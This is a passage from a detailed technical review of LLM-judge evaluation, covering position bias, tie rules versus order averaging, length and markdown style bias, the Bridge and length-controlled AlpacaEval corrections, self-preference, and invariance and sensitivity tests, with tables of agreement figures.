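| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, plain | MT-Bench agreement, swapped | MT-Bench ties, plain | MT-Bench ties, swapped | LLMBar agreement, plain | LLMBar agreement, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 12 | 54 | 83.5% | 76.0% |
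| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 98 | 131 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 14 | 83 | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 14 | 67 | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 17 | 51 | 80.0% | 78.5% |

On MT-Bench, swapping raised agreement by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, it lowered agreement for all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points, although the paper's text gives ranges of 3 to 13 and 4 to 13. The losses for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemini Flash's gain on MT-Bench was significant only before correction.

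The judges showed little position bias to remove. Soumik gave them 50 pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of pairs in which they chose the second answer from the share in which they chose the first. The result was at most 0.04 for every judge, a net difference of two pairs. This test is probably too easy, because a judge can notice that the answers are identical and declare a tie.

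The MT-Bench verdicts are a better check. Excluding ties, people preferred the answer in slot A 52% of the time, and the judges chose it 53% to 55% of the time. Gemini Flash had the largest excess, about 3 points. A skew of that size should lower agreement by about 0.1 points if the judge has a constant bias toward slot A, or by 1.6 points if it ignores the texts on some pairs and would otherwise reach 75% agreement. Flash's agreement rose by 4.7 points, much more than either estimate.

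LLM judges still change some verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in the models tested, but that may be true only of their net preference for one position. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and even the best did so 24.4% of the time. Randomness between runs probably explains only part of this. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, which tests image judges, Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap but only 10.5% when asked the same question again.

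### The tie rule explains both results

Suppose a benchmark's human labels include no ties, and a judge changes its choice on 15% of pairs when the answers swap places. On each of those pairs, the judge matches the human label in only one order, so using a single order gets about half of them right. Counting them all as ties gets none of them right, so agreement falls by about 7.5 points even though the judge is no worse at telling the answers apart.

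On a benchmark like LLMBar, the rule cannot raise agreement, because it can turn a correct verdict into a tie but cannot turn a wrong verdict into a correct one. GPT-4o lost 11.1 points, as we would expect if its choice changed with the order of the answers on about 22% of pairs.

The same logic means that any gain on MT-Bench must come from pairs that people called ties, apart from random variation between runs. The rule gains a match whenever a flipped pair is a human tie. Let t be the share of flipped pairs that people called ties. On the rest, the judge was right half the time and now never is, so the rule raises agreement when

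t > (1 − t)/2

which is true when t is more than one third. On LLMBar t is zero. On MT-Bench people called a tie on 24% of all pairs, but the share among flipped pairs is probably higher, since flips happen mostly when two answers are close. Wang and colleagues found this pattern for GPT-4, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency in judges' verdicts.

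With the plain prompt, four of the five judges called a tie on only 3% to 4% of pairs, so they were almost bound to disagree with people on most of the pairs that people called ties. Swapping let them call more ties. For Gemini Flash, swapping made 31 wrong verdicts right and 12 right verdicts wrong. Random variation must have caused some of these 43 changes, because swapping added only 34 ties.

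However, more ties did not reliably mean more agreement, because it also mattered which pairs were tied. GPT-4o gained 69 ties and 1.5 points of agreement, while Gemini Flash gained half as many ties and 4.7 points.

Soumik rejects giving ties half credit, arguing that this would inflate agreement and that real systems need a definite verdict. But a system that needs a definite verdict would not use the tie rule. It could average the two orders or even toss a coin on the flipped pairs, and the coin toss would recover the 7.5 points lost in the example.

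### Averaging helps when the bias is large

Averaging avoids this problem because it still gives a verdict on close pairs. That makes it a fairer test of whether order effects lower agreement, but there is less evidence on averaging than on the tie rule.

The clearest result comes from a slightly different task. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges rate one text by choosing from a list of five scores, and many favor certain positions in the list. The study compares a fixed list with ten balanced orderings. Balancing improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and was inconclusive in the other four. The judges that improved were those with the strongest initial bias. The study notes that balancing removes the position bias by construction but does not necessarily bring the ratings closer to people's.

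This fits the quadratic curve, on which a small skew barely lowers agreement. It also fits the ZEPO paper's averaging test, where the judge was a small model and some of the original prompts were heavily skewed.

Averaging verdicts over both orders adds very little when the single-order verdicts are already good. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes a system that chooses an answer by combining many pairwise verdicts on different solutions. The system was 97.1% accurate with both orders and 96.8% accurate with one. These figures measure accuracy rather than agreement with human raters, and combining many verdicts probably cancels some of the order effects anyway.

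Averaging can also lower accuracy because it needs a usable answer in each order. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared judging in one order with averaging over both for 18 judges on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Qwen3.6 became significantly less accurate with averaging, but only for this reason. Its answers in the swapped order were invalid for 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the first order, so it lost those pairs.

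### Claude's 11.5-point gain

The largest improvement in Soumik's study was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose MT-Bench agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. The strategy is listed as debiasing, but it combined order swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Soumik also tested each part separately:

| Strategy, Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench ties | LLMBar agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
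| Plain prompt | 58.0% | 98 | 74.0% |
| Order swapping | 58.8% | 131 | 70.0% |
| Rubric | 60.0% | 97 | 74.0% |
| Reasoning | 65.2% | 14 | 87.0% |
| All three | 69.5% | 50 | 78.0% |

Reasoning alone added more than 7 points of the 11.5-point gain, and swapping alone added less than one. With the plain prompt, Claude called about as many ties as people did, but evidently often on different pairs. Reasoning made it pick a winner nearly every time.

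Adding both the rubric and order swapping to the reasoning raised agreement by another 4.3 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 9 points on LLMBar. The tie rule would produce this pattern. Anyone choosing a strategy from the MT-Bench results alone would pick the wrong one for a task where one answer is always better.

The gain did not come from less bias towards features of the text either. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Claude's score was 0.68 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with reasoning alone and 0.73 with the combined strategy.

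Claude's preference about length also changed. On 50 pairs where the longer answer was meant to add no new facts, its score went from −0.12, a slight preference for shorter answers, to 0.14, a slight preference for longer ones. Gemini Flash's score rose from 0.24 to 0.36, and Llama's from 0.44 to 0.56. These three were the only judges whose agreement with people rose significantly under the combined strategy.

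Of the 20 comparisons between a strategy and the plain prompt on MT-Bench, five were significant in a regression analysis. Three remained significant after correction for multiple tests: the combined strategy for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and reasoning for Claude. The paper's discussion section reports only two, the number that survived correction under McNemar's test, a simpler test for paired results. No comparison for order swapping alone survived correction under either test.

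The combined strategy also gave Gemini Flash the highest agreement in the study, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per judgment. Claude with the same strategy cost about 15 times as much. This is useful in practice, but it is mainly evidence that better prompts and more ties raise agreement, and gives little evidence about whether removing order effects does.

### Is the preference for markdown a bias?

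With the plain prompt, the style scores were 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik writes that style bias exceeded length bias for every model, but Llama scored slightly higher for length, at 0.44, than for style. Swapping the order of the answers changed the style scores by no more than 0.06, as expected, because a preference for markdown does not depend on that order.

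Judges might prefer markdown because it is easier to read, so Soumik asked people about 30 of the pairs. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of their verdicts. On the same pairs the judges chose it this often:

| Judge | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
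| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

A third volunteer chose "Response 1" all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those answers. The other two volunteers agreed on 53% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The human preference rate has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, so the gap between humans and models is convincing for the two Gemini models and fairly convincing for Claude. Llama's 73% looks closer to the human rate, but Llama called most of the other pairs ties and almost never chose prose.

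Two annotators are too few to settle what readers in general prefer, and one of them knew the hypothesis. Claude's style score also differed by subject, at 1.00 on mathematics and zero on creative writing. Soumik suggests that formatting may help readers with technical answers, but the human results are not broken down by subject, so they cannot be used to test this.

### Training a judge to ignore order

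Averaging and the tie rule double the computation for every comparison, so several groups have tried to train the order effect out of the judge. The simplest way is to add training examples in both orders with the same correct answer. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) argues that this treats each order as a separate example, so the model never gets a direct reward for consistency. It proposes reinforcement learning that considers several orders together. Other researchers have changed how the model processes positions in the prompt.

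In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. The first taught it to follow a rubric, the second to resist cues such as order, length and formatting, and the third to give consistent answers whether it scored texts one at a time or compared them. Agreement with PandaLM's human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the second stage, agreement still reached 75.7%, so that stage added about 1.1 points.

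A difference that small could be noise. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 69.3%, lower than the 2-billion version's 71.5%. It is also unclear how much the second stage targeted bias. The main text describes pairs of biased and unbiased verdicts, but according to the appendix, the preferred verdicts came from a stronger judge and the others from a weaker one. Training on such pairs could improve judging in general.

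*FairJudge* claims to reduce bias but reports no flip rate or skew before and after training. The closest measure it reports is how often the judge's single scores agree with its pairwise verdicts, which rose from 60.6% to 65.5%. This agreement could rise without the order effect shrinking.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, do report bias and agreement side by side. They took pairs with human preference labels and introduced one of 12 biases into each, for example by making the worse answer sound more confident or by moving it to the first slot. Their measure of bias is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B twice with the same procedure, once with ordinary examples and once with biased examples added:

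| Measure | Ordinary training | With biased examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that bias made wrong | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on the original human-labelled pairs | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy after adding the bias | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| RewardBench | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 61.8% | 59.3% |

RMB and RM-Bench are two more preference benchmarks. The added examples nearly halved the measured bias, but accuracy fell slightly on the original pairs and on all four outside benchmarks. The paper describes general judging ability as preserved, which is fair when the comparison is with the untrained model. There is no sign that reducing bias raised agreement compared with ordinary training.

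The third row suggests that the training overcorrected. An unbiased judge should do about equally well before and after the biasing feature is added, but this one did 5.3 points better afterwards. In most of the tests, the feature is added to the worse answer, so a judge that has learned to mark down confident, long or well-formatted answers will score higher. The bias measure cannot detect this because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

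The one-point fall on the original pairs is harder to interpret. In a subset of at least 1,000 of the 4,504 pairs, the better answer is always first, so a judge that favours the first answer gets some of them right only because of their order. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B was right on about 87% of those pairs and 68% of the others. Training a judge to ignore order should lower its score on that subset even if its judgment improves.

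The four outside benchmarks don't have that flaw. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right both times. This should favor a judge that ignores order, yet the scores fell. But training results varied a lot. Accuracy on the original pairs was 76.0% with twice as many biased examples and 70.0% with three times as many. The results for trained judges also combine all 12 biases, so harm from overcorrecting the others could hide a real benefit from removing the order effect.

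## What happens when human raters share the judge's lean?

A lean towards long answers can help a judge agree with human raters, because the raters may also like long answers or the long answers may be better. Removing that lean may therefore reduce agreement. A lean towards slot A never helps, because the order is random and the slot is unrelated to which answer people prefer.

The ceiling on agreement derived earlier, 1 minus the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate, also applies to length. If people choose the longer text on 65% of pairs and a judge chooses it on 80%, the ceiling is 85%. Correcting the judge to choose the longer text on half of pairs leaves the ceiling at 85%. The ceiling is highest when the judge's rate is also 65%, but finding that target requires human ratings.

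### Why comparisons cannot separate length from quality

A common way to remove a text-feature bias is to add the feature to a statistical model of the judge's verdicts, estimate its effect and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the verdicts alone cannot support this. They add a length term to the log-odds model described earlier, so the log-odds that the judge chooses text i, shown first, over text j are

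θ_i − θ_j + c(x_i − x_j) + κ

where θ is a text's quality, x is 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's bias towards length, and κ is a constant push towards the first slot.

Order effects aside, a judge that prefers a long answer L to a short answer S with log-odds of 1.0 picks L 73% of the time. Quality might contribute 0.6 to the log-odds and length bias 0.4, or quality might contribute 0.2 and length bias 0.8. Both splits add up to 1.0, so they predict the same verdicts.

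Adding another long answer, M, doesn't help. Suppose the judge prefers L to M and M to S, each with log-odds of 0.5.

| Answer | Apparent score | Quality if the bias is 0.4 | Quality if the bias is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (long) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| M (long) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| S (short) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of qualities fit all three comparisons exactly. The bias cancels when L is compared with M, and the totals are the same when either is compared with S. But M is better than S if the bias is 0.4 and worse if it is 0.8, so the comparisons cannot show which of the two is better. Repeating them would measure the apparent scores more precisely without showing how to divide them into quality and bias. In general, adding any amount to the quality of every long text and subtracting it from the bias c leaves every prediction unchanged. Statisticians call a quantity like c *non-identifiable*.

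Xu and colleagues also checked this on real verdicts by forcing c to different values and refitting the qualities each time. In 48 sets of answers, the log-likelihood fell by 0.0000, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change the result. The proof guarantees this, so the experiment mainly confirms the calculation. They acknowledge that the mathematics would not surprise a psychometrician, but they object to researchers reporting "debiased" scores as if the data had determined them.

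The order effect doesn't have this problem, since running both orders exposes it without changing the answers. If being first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning, L beats S 82% of the time when L comes first (log-odds of 1.5) and 62% when it comes second (0.5). The average of the two log-odds is the apparent gap between L and S, 1.0, and half their difference is the order effect, 0.5. Length can't be tested this way because a naturally long answer has no otherwise identical short version to compare it with.

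### When does the correction help?

A program that fits this model will still produce a value for c if the researcher adds an assumption that makes the answer unique. Xu and colleagues test a Bayesian version that assumes in advance that quality is unrelated to length, so it treats almost any average gap between long and short answers as bias. With 30 answers, half of them long, and the paper's default settings, their formula attributes about 99% of the gap to bias, even if the long answers are better.

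In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and the feature rose, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which it began to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. It was lowest when the judge's bias was weak or there were only 15 answers, and highest when the bias was strong. A strong bias damages the ranking so much that removing it is worthwhile even if the correction also removes some real differences in quality. Developers can't use these figures as a threshold, though, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the true quality.

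Results on existing benchmarks also went both ways:

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor pairs | People | Agreement | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual pairs | People | Agreement | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural pairs | People | Agreement | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval | People | Best summaries found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | Best two answers found | 58% | 52% |

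The Neighbor and Manual pairs are adversarial, meaning the worse answer is superficially attractive. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer on 40% of Neighbor pairs, but the longer answer was better on only 13%. On the Natural pairs, the judge chose the longer answer about as often as that answer was labelled better, and the correction changed almost nothing.

The LLMBar gains are less impressive than they look, because Xu and colleagues used the correct labels to fit that correction. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would be right on about 87% of Neighbor pairs. The corrected judge's 86% may therefore come more from the link between length and correctness in those labels than from the judge's assessment of the answers.

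On SummEval, longer summaries tended to get higher human scores, so removing the effect of length also removed something the raters valued. They may have liked length itself, or the longer summaries may have covered more of the article. The Nectar result is weaker evidence about human raters because its rankings come from GPT-4. It shows that a correction can lower a judge's agreement with another model that shares its preferences.

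Xu and colleagues tested the correction on short overviews of the Moon, which they built from true and false statements so they would know each one's true quality. Each overview had six statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. In about half of the overviews, an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information followed each statement. Each set had 30 overviews, five of them fully correct, and recall was the share of those five that ranked in the top five.

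| Judge | Sets of overviews | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Recall rose by 0.20 to 0.32 on these five cheap judges. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant, because the other judges had too few sets for any gain to reach significance. Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five correct overviews without correction, so their recall could not improve. Recall fell from 0.93 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred the shorter versions.

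These were also the best possible conditions for the correction, because the experiment was designed to make length almost unrelated to quality. Even then, a simpler method that subtracts the part of each score predictable from length did just as well, with an average recall of 0.85 across the five judges. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority verdict left average recall at 0.61, the same as with no correction.

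When two answers had the same factual content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one every time, but it marked answers down for obvious filler. It seems to have rewarded the appearance of substance more than length, so the usual name for this lean, *verbosity bias*, is slightly misleading.

### Two ways to supply the missing information

The first remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is to supply the missing short counterpart by writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, then having the judge compare them. The two versions are equal in quality, so only the length bias and the order effect remain. In the earlier example, if the judge prefers the long version of identical content 60% of the time, averaged over order on the log-odds scale, the bias is 0.4 and L is better than S by 0.6. If it prefers the long version 69% of the time, the bias is 0.8 and L is better by only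 0.2.

With this design, more data does help. The evidence about c grew from 10.8 units of log-likelihood with 8 pieces of content to 172.7 with 40, while the same verdicts analysed without the pairing still gave 0.0000. The experiment measured how well the data determine c, not whether the resulting corrections find better answers.

The evaluator has to control how the texts are written, which is easy for test material and hard for answers that users have already received from a chatbot. The pairing also measures only the judge's preference for elaboration, and human raters may share it. If they also prefer the long version of identical content, removing the judge's whole preference could lower agreement with them. Soumik's markdown pairs had the same design, and human verdicts were needed to show how much of the judges' preference people shared.

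The other remedy, which the paper calls a *trusted-anchor gate*, tests the correction on a few labelled pairs and keeps it only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. This doesn't require anyone to decide whether a preference for length is a bias.

Xu and colleagues tested the gate on 60 sets of answers from five judges, drawing the labelled pairs 100 times for each set. With five labels, the gate wrongly turned the correction on in two of 6,000 trials. With ten or more labels it never did, although 60 sets are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The gate was much worse at turning the correction on when it would help, doing so 59% of the time with 40 labels. This gave an average recall of 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction was always on.

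Forty labels from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, according to the paper. Human labels would cost more, but only they test agreement with people, since a stronger model might have the same preferences as the weaker one.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known success in correcting for length came two years earlier. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers, and reports how often the chatbot wins. Its creators did not correct for length at first, because the human raters in their data showed biases similar to the judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' scores by making them write longer answers.

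*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a prompt can change a model's win rate. The baseline model won 64.3% of the time against its own standard answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. Length may have been a reasonable clue to human preference in the original data, but it becomes a poor one when developers lengthen answers to win.

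The length correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, based on which chatbot wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. It then calculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. After correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed prompts.

Agreement with human raters also rose under length control. Across 38 chatbots, the leaderboard's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98, which implies that the typical (root-mean-square) difference between a chatbot's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that length control raised agreement is weaker than the evidence that it made the leaderboard harder to game.

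Xu and colleagues' proof does not apply in its exact form to the regression, because the regression gives each chatbot one overall level of quality instead of giving every answer its own. This allows it to compare a chatbot's longer answers with its shorter ones, but it requires another assumption, that these answers are about equally good after accounting for the instruction's difficulty. If a chatbot's longer answers are better, the regression will count some of their quality as bias.

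Length control also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers of about the baseline's length. The regression attributed the cut answers' poor results to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. The final method includes a penalty on large length effects, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%.

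Other researchers quickly adopted the corrected benchmark. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used it within a few months to test new training methods, and described it as the popular benchmark with the highest correlation with Chatbot Arena. But later work questioned whether judges value length more than people do.

### Correcting towards people

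Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, argue that a correction should bring the judge's preference to the human level, not to zero. Suppose people add 0.5 to a long answer's log-odds and a judge adds 0.8. Removing the judge's whole preference widens the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.5. If the judge adds only 0.3, it already values length less than people do, and removing its preference widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.5.

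Their method, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying preference, and that the judge's score differs from it in a regular way:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × features

Bridge first turns the judge's probabilities for each verdict into a single score. It then fits the human verdicts using that score and features such as length, tone and formatting. A negative γ for a feature means the judge gives that feature less weight than people do. Bridge can estimate γ because it uses human labels, which provide information that comparisons alone don't.

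The researchers applied it to six judges on 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions and on BigGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores. They began with 47 features and combined those that were closely related. Three of the resulting features differed significantly between judges and people on Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
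| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

All six judges appeared to value length less than people did on both benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used in AlpacaEval, did too. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that their findings conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues because one study covered individual answers and the other covered rankings of chatbots.

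GPT-4o-mini's measured length bias depends on the reference. It favoured longer answers far too much compared with the labels on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, but apparently too little compared with the votes on Chatbot Arena. Both findings can be true, because LLMBar's labels record which answer followed the instruction, while Arena's votes record which answer users preferred.

The size of the length effect is doubtful, however, because Bridge's equation does not account for random errors in the judge's scores. Suppose a judge values length exactly as much as people do, but its scores also contain errors that vary as much as everything else people care about. These errors make the scores a less reliable guide to human preference, so the regression also uses length to predict what people chose. In a simple linear version of the model, if both people and the judge add 0.5 for length, γ comes out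 at −0.5, which wrongly implies that the judge gives length no weight.

The published figures fit this explanation fairly well. For every judge, the creativity coefficient is between 0.59 and 0.68 times the length coefficient, as expected if people's tastes determine the coefficients' relative sizes and each judge's errors determine their overall scale. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similarity between judges to shared training data and methods, which is also possible. Errors are a less natural explanation for the bold text coefficient, because its positive sign would mean that people dislike bold text, other things being equal.

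Bridge can still be useful even if γ exaggerates the difference in taste, because length can legitimately help predict what people will prefer when a judge is unreliable. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the judge's scores to fit a set of 20 to 320 human labels, without any features. Adding the features reduced prediction error further on both benchmarks but noticeably raised accuracy only on Chatbot Arena.

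### Do judges prefer their own writing, or better writing?

Many studies have found that LLM judges favour their own answers, which is called *self-preference*. As with length, this preference can be justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the better one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measures mix justified preference with bias, and proposes comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted outside judgments of their quality.

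Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was correct. In pairs with one correct answer, they found that when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

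A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to the correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to see the error. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave an average probability of 62% that its own wrong answer was better than the correct one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 19-point difference is evidence that authorship mattered.

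Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer significant. More of the effect tended to remain in larger models. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 was more lenient towards other models' inferior summaries than towards its own. The summary results are less secure than those for questions with known answers because they depend on quality labels from another LLM.

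The judges still preferred the wrong answers, so the 90% figure is not good news. Roytburg and colleagues' result means that hiding or correcting for authorship would fix only a small part of the problem, because most of these errors would have happened regardless of who wrote the answer.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference can persist even when the criteria are completely objective. Judges decided whether code would pass specific tests, and the researchers ran the tests to check. Eight of 12 judges were significantly more likely to pass failing code if they had written it themselves. For GPT-5 the ratio was about 20 to 1, but it compares small error rates, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts. When the criteria were simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed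 a significant effect.

Blind spots, rather than a preference for their own style, could explain the judges' coding result. When a model writes code that fails a test, it has usually overlooked something, and it may overlook the same thing as a judge. Pombal and colleagues report that the effect remains after controlling for difficulty, but a task of average difficulty can still hit one model's blind spot. Using a panel of models from different companies reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, as we would expect if the models share some blind spots.

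*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews much of this evidence and concludes that most reported self-preference may come from flawed measurement. A large study from later that year, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of it is real, at least in the sense that models rate their own answers differently from how other models rate them. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The researchers could hold the answer fixed by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

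| Judge | Own answer beat a competitor | Places higher than other judges ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost every competitor's, but the judges as a group also ranked Opus first, so the other judges shared most of that preference. Qwen 3.8 27B rarely chose its own answers, but it ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did. Counting how often each model chose its own answers would have made Opus look the most biased and Qwen the least, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias relative to the other judges' rankings.

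The models don't seem to have favored answers because they were labeled as their own. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, the average effect fell slightly, by 0.09 places. More likely, a model writes in the way it considers good and then judges by the same standard. Length was part of that shared standard, since answers twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's standard is a bias depends on whose preferences matter. If doctors' preferences match Sol's, Sol is the better judge and the other seven are wrong about its answers. The study's review by doctors was incomplete when the paper appeared, so it does not yet show whether Sol or the other seven agree better with people.

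## Can a balanced and consistent judge still be wrong, and would the benchmarks show it?

AlpacaEval's "longest" judge always chooses the longer answer, so it would pass every check of balance and consistency, but it would also choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

Catching this judge takes a different kind of test, in which someone makes an answer better or worse and checks whether the verdict changes.

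### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, sort edits by what they do to the correct verdict, and define two measures:

- *Invariance* is the share of irrelevant edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of relevant edits after which the judge changes its verdict.

Whether an edit is relevant depends on what the judge is asked to assess. Rewriting a sentence in formal language shouldn't affect a verdict on its accuracy, but it could affect a verdict on its tone. A small edit can also matter more than a large one, since changing "some" to "all" can make a true claim false, while a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning.

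A judge can have high invariance and no sensitivity. If it gives the same verdict on every text, its invariance is 1 and its sensitivity is 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A perfect judge scores 1 on both. A judge that is perfect on 30% of texts and gives a fixed verdict on the rest has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Varying that percentage produces any sensitivity from 0 to 1 while invariance stays at 1.

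High sensitivity doesn't guarantee invariance either, since a judge that changed its verdict after every edit would have a sensitivity of 1 and an invariance of 0. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of invariance and sensitivity is possible. They imagine a judge that flips a weighted coin to decide whether to change its verdict, using one coin after irrelevant edits and another after relevant ones, where each coin can have any weight.

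The proof only rules out a logical connection. Real judges could still tend to have both qualities or neither, and it would take experiments to find out.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges respond when a scientific claim is edited to go further than its evidence. In one example from their instructions to annotators, "results suggest M may reduce noise" becomes "M reduces noise". Other edits widened a claim to new populations, removed the conditions under which researchers had observed an effect, or added words such as "substantially". Irrelevant edits changed formatting, formality or clause order.

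One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three human annotators then decided whether each edit had changed the claim, so that the test would not depend on a model's opinion. They compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence in each pair was the original, and any two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. The researchers kept 246 relevant edits and 96 irrelevant ones.

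They asked seven judges for graded scores and turned the scores into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above.

| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
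| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

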